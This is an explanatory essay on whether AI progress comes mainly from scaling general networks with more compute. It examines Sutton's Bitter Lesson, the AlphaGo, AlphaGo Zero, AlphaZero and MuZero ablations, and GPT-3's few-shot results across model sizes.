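# Does scaling simple networks explain AI progress? The evidence from AlphaGo to MuZero and from GPT-3

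## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Between 2016 and 2020, two series of AI systems changed what many people expected of the field. Google's DeepMind built the first. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, and its successors (AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero) mastered more games while relying on less human knowledge. OpenAI built the second series, the GPT models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was over a hundred times the size of its predecessor. It could translate, do simple sums and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples, without separate training for any of these tasks.

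Many observers concluded, both from the systems from AlphaGo to MuZero and from GPT-3, that progress in AI comes mainly from training simple, general networks with more and more computing power, and much less from what experts know about the task. If that is right, advanced AI could arrive sooner than most people had supposed, because money can buy computing power.

The conclusion runs together three claims, which can be true or false separately:

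- **A.** People can take hand-built knowledge out of a system without making it perform worse. Hand-built knowledge means facts or rules about a domain that people write into the system, such as the value of a chess piece or a rule of grammar.
- **B.** A general network gets steadily better as it grows.
- **C.** A and B hold so widely that general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, depends mainly on computing power.

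A could hold without B if a better learning method made expert rules unnecessary in a network of the same size. If a general network improved with every enlargement but still performed worse than a specialised system at any affordable size, B could hold without A. Both could hold for Go and English text but fail for household robots, in which case C would be false. The game programs are evidence mainly about A and GPT-3 mainly about B, and neither tested C.

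### Networks, training and search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network's size is its number of parameters; GPT-3 has 175 billion. Its architecture is the way its computations are connected, which the designers fix before training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network as a function (p, v) = f(s; θ), where s is a board position and θ is the set of parameters. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

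Training adjusts the parameters little by little so as to reduce the loss, which is the average prediction error. AlphaZero's loss is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game and π is the list of move probabilities that the program arrived at after looking ahead. The first term grows when the network misjudges who will win, the second when it gives a low probability to moves that looked good on reflection. The third keeps the parameters from becoming too large. A text model has a simpler loss, the average of −log(probability) over the words that actually came next. If the model gives the right word a probability of one in ten every time, its loss is log 10, or about 2.3.

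In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers, such as Go positions paired with the moves that strong players chose. GPT-3 learns in a similar way, but its answers come from the text itself. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which the system plays against copies of itself. AlphaZero combines self-play with tree search, looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The network suggests moves for the search to examine, and the search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The network then learns to choose that move without searching, which improves the next search.

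Compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen puts GPT-3's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and notes that this is only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Compute differs from size because a laboratory can multiply its compute many times over without adding parameters. For AlphaZero, for example, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games of self-play and only 64 to adjust the network.

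The last term is inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. A convolutional network, the standard design for images in those years, applies the same small filter across the picture, so it can detect a pattern learned in one corner anywhere else. Silver and colleagues point out that this design suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere on the board, better than chess, where a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row.

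### Where human knowledge gets in

Traditional chess programs show what hand-built knowledge looks like when there is a lot of it. Stockfish, a leading program of 2016, scored a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king, each with a weight that its programmers had tuned partly by hand. Such features are the obvious place to look for human knowledge, but there are five:

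1. *Input features*, the description of the situation that the system receives. NeuroChess, an early learning program, fed its network 175 features of human design. AlphaZero's network receives the positions of the pieces and a few facts that the rules require, such as whether castling is still legal.
2. *Architecture*. Whoever chooses a convolutional network has already told it that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.
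3. *Training data*. Records of expert games and photographs with labels carry what people know, and so does most of the text on the internet.
4. *The reward or the environment*. Someone has to define success and provide a world to practise in. The rules of Go do both. A self-driving car may need a simulator, which engineers must build and then correct when it departs from real roads.
5. *The search procedure*. Stockfish skips many lines of play by rules of thumb, one of which supposes that passing would be worse than any legal move.

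A system can lose knowledge in one of these places and gain it in another, so Claim A is only interesting if the total amount of knowledge goes down.

### Sutton's essay

The best-known case for the claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published on 13 March 2019, before GPT-3. *The Bitter Lesson* starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades, though researchers mostly work as if it were constant. The price is nearly constant within a single project, so adding knowledge of the domain is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it win. Sutton names two of these, search and learning. Researchers can in principle pursue both knowledge and computation,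 but working on one leaves less time for the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton describes a historical pattern with four steps. Researchers build what they know into their systems. This helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. Progress then levels off, or the built-in knowledge even hinders it. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who took the opposite approach. In chess, deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with the addition of self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later went further in that direction. In computer vision,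 researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with networks that learn their own.

The vision example is less tidy than the others. Sutton says that modern networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but a few paragraphs later he lists symmetries among the things people should stop building in, and convolution is such a symmetry. The roboticist Rodney Brooks picked up on this within days. His *A Better Lesson* argues that people have moved their knowledge into the network design, the labels and the training regime rather than removing it, and that calling the result knowledge-free is "sleight of hand". In terms of the list above, the knowledge has moved from the first place to the second and third. That is a fair description of image recognition in 2019, but it overlooks how much more widely the new kind of knowledge applies. A rule about rooks is useful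 only in chess, whereas convolution works for photographs, medical scans and Go boards. Replacing the first kind of knowledge with the second is real progress towards generality, even if some built-in knowledge remains.

Readers have often taken Sutton to mean that only size matters. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a study of efficient network design, traces the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to this reading and argues that scale is necessary but cannot alone explain recent progress. Sutton agrees at least that algorithms matter. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he restates the lesson as a demand for "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation". His essay is about compute and does not mention network size.

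Sutton also does not count language models as clear support for his argument. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he grants that they use computation on a massive scale but says they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Whether or not that prediction proves right, his description is accurate. GPT-3 was not given grammar rules, but its training data consisted largely of what people had written, so it is limited as evidence about claim A.

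### The strong and the weak scaling hypothesis

Branwen, writing after GPT-3 appeared, went further than Sutton. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. Branwen ascribes the weak hypothesis to DeepMind, though the laboratory did not put it in these words. On this view, researchers still have to find the right algorithms one at a time, roughly as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Each module will be large and expensive and will improve with scale, but someone has to invent it first.

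Under both hypotheses, a good component improves as it grows, and general AI will take enormous amounts of compute. If the strong hypothesis is true, the necessary architecture already exists, or nearly does, and only hardware, data and money are still needed. If the weak hypothesis is true, general AI also requires an unknown number of inventions, and enlarging today's networks will not replace them. Under the weak hypothesis, therefore, claim B is true of each module, but claim C is false.

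Branwen argues that size should bring new behaviour, not just better versions of the old. On this account, a network first finds the easiest way to lower its loss, which is memorising when data is scarce. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. The internet contains far too many sums to store, so the method becomes the easier solution, and training favours it in any network big enough to hold it. The same should apply to grammar, facts and eventually reasoning.

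Branwen recognizes that the argument does not establish how much text or how large a network the harder abilities require. They could have required more text than exists, but GPT-3 convinced Branwen that the amounts were within reach. Branwen still admits to not knowing which abilities a given further fall in loss would bring, and to knowing nobody who does. Claim B is easiest to establish for loss, but Claim C is about abilities, and a smooth loss curve does not show when particular abilities will appear.

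### Deep Blue and what survives of the lesson

Sutton's first example, Deep Blue, is also the most vulnerable, because the IBM machine that beat Kasparov combined large-scale search with human knowledge of chess. At its peak it searched around 200 million positions a second. But as the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in notes on the essay, it judged those positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. One feature concerned rooks whose path a pawn blocks. If the pawn could capture another pawn, and so might soon leave the file, the rook received about half the credit it would have had on an open file. Deep Blue's builders thought this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. In their own summary, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory to a special search chip, parallel hardware and search extensions, but also to a complex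 evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

Nielsen does not think that this refutes Sutton. AlphaZero and MuZero had no hand-made chess features and went on to play better than any human, as Sutton's essay would lead one to expect. But Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Nielsen guesses, without offering evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. That seems a safe guess, since the training took thousands of chips of a kind nobody could have bought then. This leaves the claim that hand-built knowledge wins first and general methods overtake it later, at a date Sutton does not give.

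In some fields the date may be far off. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which calculates the behaviour of subatomic particles on a grid. Ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless there until researchers build in the symmetries of the problem. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds protein folding and molecular dynamics as examples, and suggests the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

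The supply of data also matters. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) uses a formal economic model of learning to prove that, in the model, conceptual knowledge makes up for scarce data and loses its value when data are abundant. Data are abundant for both Go and English text. A Go program can generate as many games as its owners will pay for, and OpenAI could draw on text from the internet. Success with Go and text is therefore weak evidence about fields where each data point requires a laboratory experiment.

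A can be true without C being true. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but distinguishes engineers' knowledge of a domain from a system's concentration on it. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, while the system still benefits from working only on proteins. The result would be many specialised networks, each with little hand-built knowledge.

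The remaining premise is that computation will keep getting cheaper. Brooks objected in 2019 that the growth of computing power on a single chip was slowing sharply. Nielsen also expected a gradual slowdown, but guessed that computing power per unit of cost might still grow another millionfold over the next few decades, partly through specialised chips. If Brooks is nearer the truth, the overtaking would take much longer than it did in chess, even if A and B are both correct.

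### What each kind of evidence can show

Successive systems provide the most vivid evidence, but also the hardest to interpret, because their developers rarely change one thing at a time. Between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, for example, Silver and colleagues changed the training loop, the use of symmetry and the tuning of the search. Experiments that vary only size avoid this problem but answer a narrower question.

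| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Series of successive systems | A in one domain: a system without the knowledge does as well or better | Which of several changes made the difference; whether A holds elsewhere |
| Controlled experiments on size | B, within the range of sizes tested | A; whether the trend continues; which abilities a lower loss brings |
| Comparisons with specialised systems | Where A holds or fails at present, and so how far C could reach | Whether more compute would later reverse the result |
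| Statistical accounts of past progress | For C, the rough shares of compute, data and algorithms | Separate causes, where all three grew together |
| Laboratory records | For C, what developers changed as their systems improved | What would have happened had they changed something else |
| Forecasts | How strongly people took the results to support C | Whether A, B or C is true |

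## What was removed and what stayed from AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero between 2015 and 2019. At each step, its engineers removed something that people had supplied to the previous program: first the records of human games, then the adjustments that suited only Go, and finally the use of the rules in looking ahead. In DeepMind's tests, play never got worse. This is good evidence for claim A in games, though its strength depends on what else the engineers changed and what they kept throughout.

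### AlphaGo, which learned from people first

The methods that worked in chess had failed in Go because nobody could write a useful formula for scoring a position. The best Go programs before AlphaGo reached the level of a strong amateur using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it and counting the wins. AlphaGo kept the search and added neural networks to guide it.

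*Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games (Plaat, 2026), describes AlphaGo's three networks. A convolutional network with 13 layers suggested moves, and a similar one with 14 layers estimated who would win. These two received the board as 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers. Some grids marked the stones, while others contained things a player would have to work out, such as how many stones a move would capture or whether a ladder (a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn to read in advance) would succeed. The third network was much cruder, relied on patterns of three by three points, and played the quick games. It matched the expert's move only 24% of the time, against 57% for the 13-layer network, but it was 1,500 times faster.

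DeepMind first trained the large move network for three weeks to imitate people, using about 28 million positions from 160,000 human games. It then improved the network with one day of self-play. Without any search, the imitating network won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, while the version with self-play won 85%. DeepMind trained the network that estimated the winner on another 30 million positions, all from self-play. So AlphaGo already relied heavily on its own games, although the finished program used the weaker, imitating network to guide its search. Its developers guessed that this network gave weight to a wider range of good moves, whereas the stronger one concentrated on a single move.

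During a game, AlphaGo judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played from that position. One distributed version ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol five months later to the combination of expert positions, self-play and search. That is fair, because the match result can't show how much each contributed.

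### How search and learning improve each other

The three later programs share one algorithm. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero it works like this:

1. The network returns p and v for a position.
2. The program runs a fixed number of simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program passes the estimate back to every move along the line.
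3. The program counts how often the simulations chose each first move. These counts, turned into probabilities, are π. It plays a move accordingly and repeats the process until the game ends with a result z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. The new network then plays the next games.

In the second step, each simulation picks the move a with the highest value of

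Q(a) + C · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average estimate found so far after that move, n(a) is the number of times the simulations have tried it, N is the total for all moves, and C is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected. Take C = 1 and N = 100. A move with a probability of 0.1 that no simulation has tried gets a bonus of 1, so the search will probably look at it next. After nine tries the bonus is down to 0.1, and the move must survive on its results.

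The term −π · log p in AlphaZero's loss moves p towards π in the fourth step. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.1, and the search used 60% of its simulations on it. That move adds −0.6 × log 0.1, or about 1.4, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the contribution falls to about 0.3.

During self-play, the program still gets outside information from the rules, which determine exactly which position follows from each move and who won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes search as policy improvement, because it turns the network's suggestions into better ones, and self-play with search as policy evaluation, because it tests how well those better suggestions do. Plaat adds that self-play can be quicker than learning from masters because the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, so the examples start easy and get harder at a suitable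 pace.

Search also contributes much of the finished player's strength. Plaat puts AlphaGo Zero's network without search about 2,000 rating points below the full program, a gap at which the weaker side would be expected to win about one game in 100,000.

### AlphaGo Zero and the missing human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began with random play and used no human games. Its input was 17 grids showing the stones of each colour in the last eight positions and whose turn it was. It used one network instead of three. The network was made of residual blocks, in which a shortcut adds the input of a pair of layers to their output. This makes it possible to train much deeper networks. The program ran 1,600 simulations per move and played 4.9 million games in three days. A new version of the network replaced the old one in self-play only if it won at least 55% of the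 games between them.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had passed the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It played on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs), while its opponent used 48. During training it rediscovered many of the standard corner openings that people had worked out over centuries, and it later favoured variations of its own. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) notes that other groups have since repeated the approach in Go and other games.

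It is hard to draw a lesson from the removal of the human games because DeepMind changed several other things at the same time. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) reports that DeepMind also dropped the quick simulated games and the hand-made features, merged the move and value networks, and replaced plain convolutional layers with residual blocks. The network also grew from 13 layers to 39 in one version and 79 in another. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say that all the differences helped but give most of the credit to the new learning algorithm.

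DeepMind's ablations allow a partial check. They use Elo ratings, in which the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 600 gives 97%.

One ablation compared a network trained by self-play with one trained on human games. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours. The network trained on human games levelled off near 3,500 Elo points, while the self-play network passed 4,000. A player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95%. The self-play network was worse throughout at predicting professionals' moves, so its greater strength did not come from imitating them better.

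Two other ablations tested the network's architecture. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* reports a gain of about 600 points from using one network with two outputs instead of two networks, and another 600 from residual blocks. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) also reports that the joint residual network performed much better than the plain convolutional designs. In Plaat's explanation of the first gain, the joint network predicted moves slightly less well but judged the winner better, and having to do both jobs kept it from fitting either too closely. Each design choice was worth about as much as the difference between imitation and self-play. Neither relied on knowledge of Go or on more computing power, but both came from people who knew a lot about neural networks.

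None of these ablations is quite the right one. The original AlphaGo did not merely imitate people. It started with imitation and continued with self-play, so the fair comparison would be a modern network with a human start against the same network without one. The nearest thing to it is AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that beat the world's top players online around New Year 2017. Master still learned from human games and used hand-made features, but it ran on the same four TPUs as AlphaGo Zero. Its rating was 4,858. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days with its larger network. The difference of 327 points gives an expected score of

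1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) ≈ 0.87

and in DeepMind's match AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11, so here the ratings and the match agree.

Silver and Hassabis's chart rates the version that beat Lee Sedol at roughly 3,700. AlphaGo Zero was rated nearly 1,500 points higher, but Master, which still used human games, had already made more than three quarters of that gain. These ratings fit Claim A, which requires only that removing human knowledge doesn't weaken play. The more exciting idea, that human knowledge had been holding the program back, rests on the last 327 points, which may be partly due to differences in training.

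### AlphaZero and the adjustments for Go

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero no Go strategy but still designed parts of the program for Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so DeepMind trained the network on all eight versions of each position and rotated or reflected positions at random during search. It also designed the program for games that end in a win or a loss, and tuned the search settings for Go.

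For AlphaZero, at the end of 2017, Silver and colleagues dropped the symmetries, allowed for draws and used the same search settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except for a noise level that depended on the typical number of legal moves. They also removed the contest between old and new networks and instead updated a single network continuously. Each game still had its own input and output. For chess, the input was 119 grids and the output covered 4,672 possible moves. The way moves were encoded seems not to matter much, because when the team used a plain list of moves for chess and shogi instead of a stack of grids, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost the same.

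DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. In 100-game matches at a minute a move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo at shogi with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. These scores correspond to Elo leads of about 100 and 400 points. The chess result is less lopsided than the absence of losses suggests, though draws are common at that level and narrow the Elo gap.

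AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer chess positions, about 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million. It did far more arithmetic on each position and used learned judgement to choose which positions to examine. It also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, contrary to a common belief that traditional search was inherently better for chess. AlphaZero's total computation was large, but its selectivity counts against reading "search" in Sutton's lesson as examining as many positions as possible. Stockfish's developers later adopted neural networks themselves.

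Go offers a nearly clean test of how much the symmetries helped. AlphaZero did not use them and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, but it had trained on more than four times as many games (21 million against 4.9 million), with half as many simulations per move. This is the kind of exchange that Sutton describes, and it suggests that built-in knowledge of this sort mainly saves data. Silver and colleagues did not attempt the much longer training that had produced the strongest AlphaGo Zero, so their match does not show whether the general program would have matched the specialised one at its best.

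### MuZero and the rules

Up to this point the programs had always known the rules. While searching, AlphaZero could ask a perfect simulator what the board would look like after any move. Most practical problems come without such a simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with something the program learns for itself. MuZero has three functions:

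- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns what the program has observed so far into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns the expected reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

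The search runs as before, except that it moves from one hidden state to the next instead of between real board positions. In training, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, feeds the actual moves into the dynamics function for five steps, and compares its predictions with what happened. The loss adds up the errors in reward, value and move probabilities over these steps. No term in the loss requires the hidden state to resemble the board, so the program can represent the game in any way that helps it predict those three things.

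Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses of the rules that MuZero's learned model replaces: working out the next position, ruling out illegal moves during the search, and recognising the end of the game. Some knowledge of the rules remained. The program still receives a list of legal moves for the first move of each search, and self-play still runs in the real game, where the rules block illegal moves and determine the winner. In chess, the team lengthened the input from 8 past positions to 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly, a choice that depended on knowing the drawing rules. MuZero therefore plans without the rules, but the system as a whole still relies on some knowledge of them.

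DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs for MuZero's self-play in each board game. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its learned model remained effective even in searches of ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than those used in training.

The same algorithm also played 57 Atari video games from the images on the screen. Researchers score these games on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. MuZero's median was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, which did not plan ahead. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before earning any points, MuZero scored zero, while the human tester scored about 4,750.

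Search during play mattered less in video games than in Go. A trained network played well with just one simulation per move, and its score rose with more simulations but levelled off at about 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect it levelled off because the learned model was less accurate for video games than for Go. Search was still useful during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced MuZero's training method with R2D2's, which doesn't use search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This is one of the few comparisons in the series that changes the method while holding size constant.

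### Marcus's argument about innate structure

DeepMind kept convolution and tree search in all four programs. Each program could also play as many games as computing time allowed, in an exact copy of the real game, and received an unambiguous score.

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the structure left in the program supports the opposite conclusion. Marcus writes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of innate algorithms, innate representations, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three. AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in tree search, convolutional layers suited to a board on which patterns recur, the rules, the shape of the board, and its symmetries. DeepMind's earlier Atari player had neither tree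 search nor the rules, and Marcus thought it safe to assume that it could not have mastered Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero owed its success partly to the additional structure.

Marcus is right that "blank slate" was an exaggeration, and the 2,000 points that search adds to AlphaGo Zero's play show how much one built-in component can matter. His case is weaker as an objection to claim A, because he counts so much as innate, including the number of layers, the learning rate and the choice of training examples. By that definition every program has a lot of innate structure, so the interesting question is what kind of structure it has.

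DeepMind's side replies that the structure is generic. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's algorithm "fully generic", and Plaat stresses that only the input and output layers had to change from game to game. Tree search is useful wherever one choice leads to another and someone can predict the consequences, while a grid marking ladders is useful only in Go. Replacing such grids with tree search reduces the total domain knowledge, which is what claim A is about, even if plenty of engineering remains.

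MuZero later partly tested a prediction by Marcus. He had noted that DeepMind had not yet reported results for its board-game method on Atari, and expected that a system able to handle both would need more innate machinery than either existing system had alone. He was half right, because a in his notation went up but k, the knowledge of particular games, went down. MuZero has a learned model that AlphaZero lacks and tree search that the earlier Atari player lacked. DeepMind also adjusted the machinery for the two families of games, using 800 simulations per move for board games and 50 for Atari, and treating reward differently. Better general machinery made up for the reduction in specific knowledge, which supports claim A but is evidence against the view that machinery no longer matters.

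Another of Marcus's arguments holds up better after MuZero. He says that researchers who strip a system down until it does well on one narrow class of problems can conclude that what remains is enough for that class, but should be less confident the further they move from it. AlphaZero's class was games with two players, strict winners and losers, no chance, no hidden information and a fixed set of moves. MuZero no longer needed two players or a winner and a loser. Its model still assumed that each action has one definite outcome, and its designers say that it does not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero also does not consult a perfect simulator while choosing a move, but it still needs one, or the real environment, to play its millions of practice games. A Go program can lose a million games in an afternoon without harming anyone, but a household robot could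 not safely practice by failing that often.

### The size of the networks

The series is much less informative about claim B, since DeepMind hardly enlarged its networks after AlphaGo Zero. Most layers in these networks have about 590,000 weights (3 × 3 × 256 × 256), and each residual block has two such layers, so a 20-block network has about 23 million parameters. GPT-3 has more than 7,000 times as many. AlphaZero used a 20-block network, the same size as the one in the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. MuZero has two stacks of 16 blocks, one for representation and one for dynamics, which makes it somewhat larger than AlphaZero in total, at perhaps 38 million parameters. But each step of its search passes through only one stack, and it still played Go slightly better than AlphaZero.

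The clearest difference in network size was between the two versions of AlphaGo Zero, which had 20 and 40 blocks. The larger one reached the highest rating, 5,185, but it also trained for 40 days instead of three. The ratings from this single comparison don't show how much each change contributed. Plaat reports that the team thought 40 blocks improved play too little to justify the extra computation and chose 20 for the tournament version, which is consistent with the 100–0 match. Other researchers later ran experiments that systematically varied the size of AlphaZero-style networks.

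Computing power is another matter. DeepMind used a great deal of it, and spent it on tens of millions of games, with hundreds of simulations for every move, rather than on parameters. The programs thus support Sutton's claim about computation much better than the popular version about ever larger networks. Set against the five places where human knowledge can enter a system, the reductions look like this:

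| | Input features | Architecture | Training data | Reward or environment | Search procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Stones, plus hand-made features such as ladders | Convolution; separate networks for moves and value | Human games, then self-play; board symmetries | Exact rules of Go; win or loss | Tree search with exact rules, plus quick games based on small patterns |
| AlphaGo Zero | Stones in recent positions; side to move | Convolution with residual blocks; one joint network | Self-play; board symmetries | Exact rules of Go; win or loss | Tree search with exact rules; board symmetries; settings tuned for Go |
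| AlphaZero | Pieces in recent positions; facts required by the rules | As AlphaGo Zero, with input and output fitted to each game | Self-play only | Exact rules of each game; win, draw or loss | Tree search with exact rules; nearly the same settings for all games |
| MuZero | Recent positions, or screen images and past actions | Convolution with residual blocks; learned model of the game | Its own play only | A running game that enforces the rules and gives the score | Tree search in the learned model; legal moves supplied only at the first step |

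## GPT-3 and the replacement of task-specific language systems

OpenAI's GPT models grew out of a field in which each task had its own program, and progress on one task did little to improve the others. A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, learned from sentences that linguists had analysed by hand. A translation system learned from pairs of sentences in two languages. A question-answering system usually combined a search engine with a network that composed an answer from the documents the search engine found.

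*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes how researchers gradually stopped designing a separate network for each task. They began with word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns from a large body of text and that are similar for words with similar uses. Anyone could reuse the vectors, but each task still needed its own network to process them. Later networks represented each word in the context of its sentence, but researchers still added a separate design on top for each task. Around 2018, researchers began to train a single network in two phases. In pretraining, the network learned to predict words in a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, researchers adjusted its parameters on labelled examples of one task. The same architecture now worked for every task, but each new task still required thousands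 or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

GPT-1 (2018) belongs to this stage. It dropped the task-specific architecture but kept the fine-tuning. GPT-1 is a Transformer, a network that calculates, for each word, how much weight to give the surrounding words. This weighting is called attention, and in the GPT models it covers only earlier words. GPT-1 had about 100 million parameters and, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), 12 layers.

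GPT-2 (2019), with 1.5 billion parameters, dropped the fine-tuning too. To get a summary, a user could paste in an article, add "tl;dr", and let the model continue. The results were usually poor. GPT-2 answered only 4% of the questions in the Natural Questions test, and on a test of conversation about a passage it scored more than 35 points below the best fine-tuned systems of 2020.

GPT-3's design was only slightly simpler than GPT-2's. OpenAI dropped the filter that had kept GPT-2's training text almost entirely English, and otherwise mostly scaled GPT-2 up. The larger model lost less performance by going without task-specific training, and on some tasks it could match systems that had been trained extensively for them.

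### One design at eight sizes

GPT-3 uses GPT-2's architecture, except that attention in some layers covers only nearby words, which saves computation. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions, from 125 million parameters in 12 layers to 175 billion in 96. They trained each one to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of texts. Since the number of tokens was the same, training compute grew roughly in proportion to size, increasing about 1,400 times from the smallest model to the largest. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of a larger network and the extra computation needed to train it.

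Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 is less informative because the training text also grew. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, lists 40 gigabytes of training text for GPT-2 and 570 for GPT-3.

OpenAI gave GPT-3 its tasks as text to continue. A prompt for one of the word puzzles looks like this:

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
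blesta = stable
nterwi =
```

The puzzle moves letters from the end of a word to the front, so the right continuation is "winter". Given a description of the task but no example (the zero-shot setting), the largest model solved 4% of these puzzles. It solved 22% with one example and 38% with 100 examples (few-shot).

This surprised people because a neural network normally learns by having its parameters adjusted, but here the parameters stayed fixed and the examples were only input. OpenAI had not trained the model to learn from examples either. Brown and colleagues, who call this ability in-context learning, suggest that ordinary text often repeats the same small task several times in a row, as a glossary or a list of sums does. A network that picks up the pattern and continues it will predict such passages better, so training on prediction alone can produce the ability. According to *The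 AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked it, and participants in the workshop found it remarkable that it came merely from a larger model and more text.

### Results by size

These are few-shot scores, in percent, for five of the eight models:

| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best fine-tuned system in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
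| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 | – |
| Words with cycled letters | 4.6 | 14.5 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 37.9 | – |
| Inference between sentences (ANLI, round 1; chance is 33.3) | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 73.8 |

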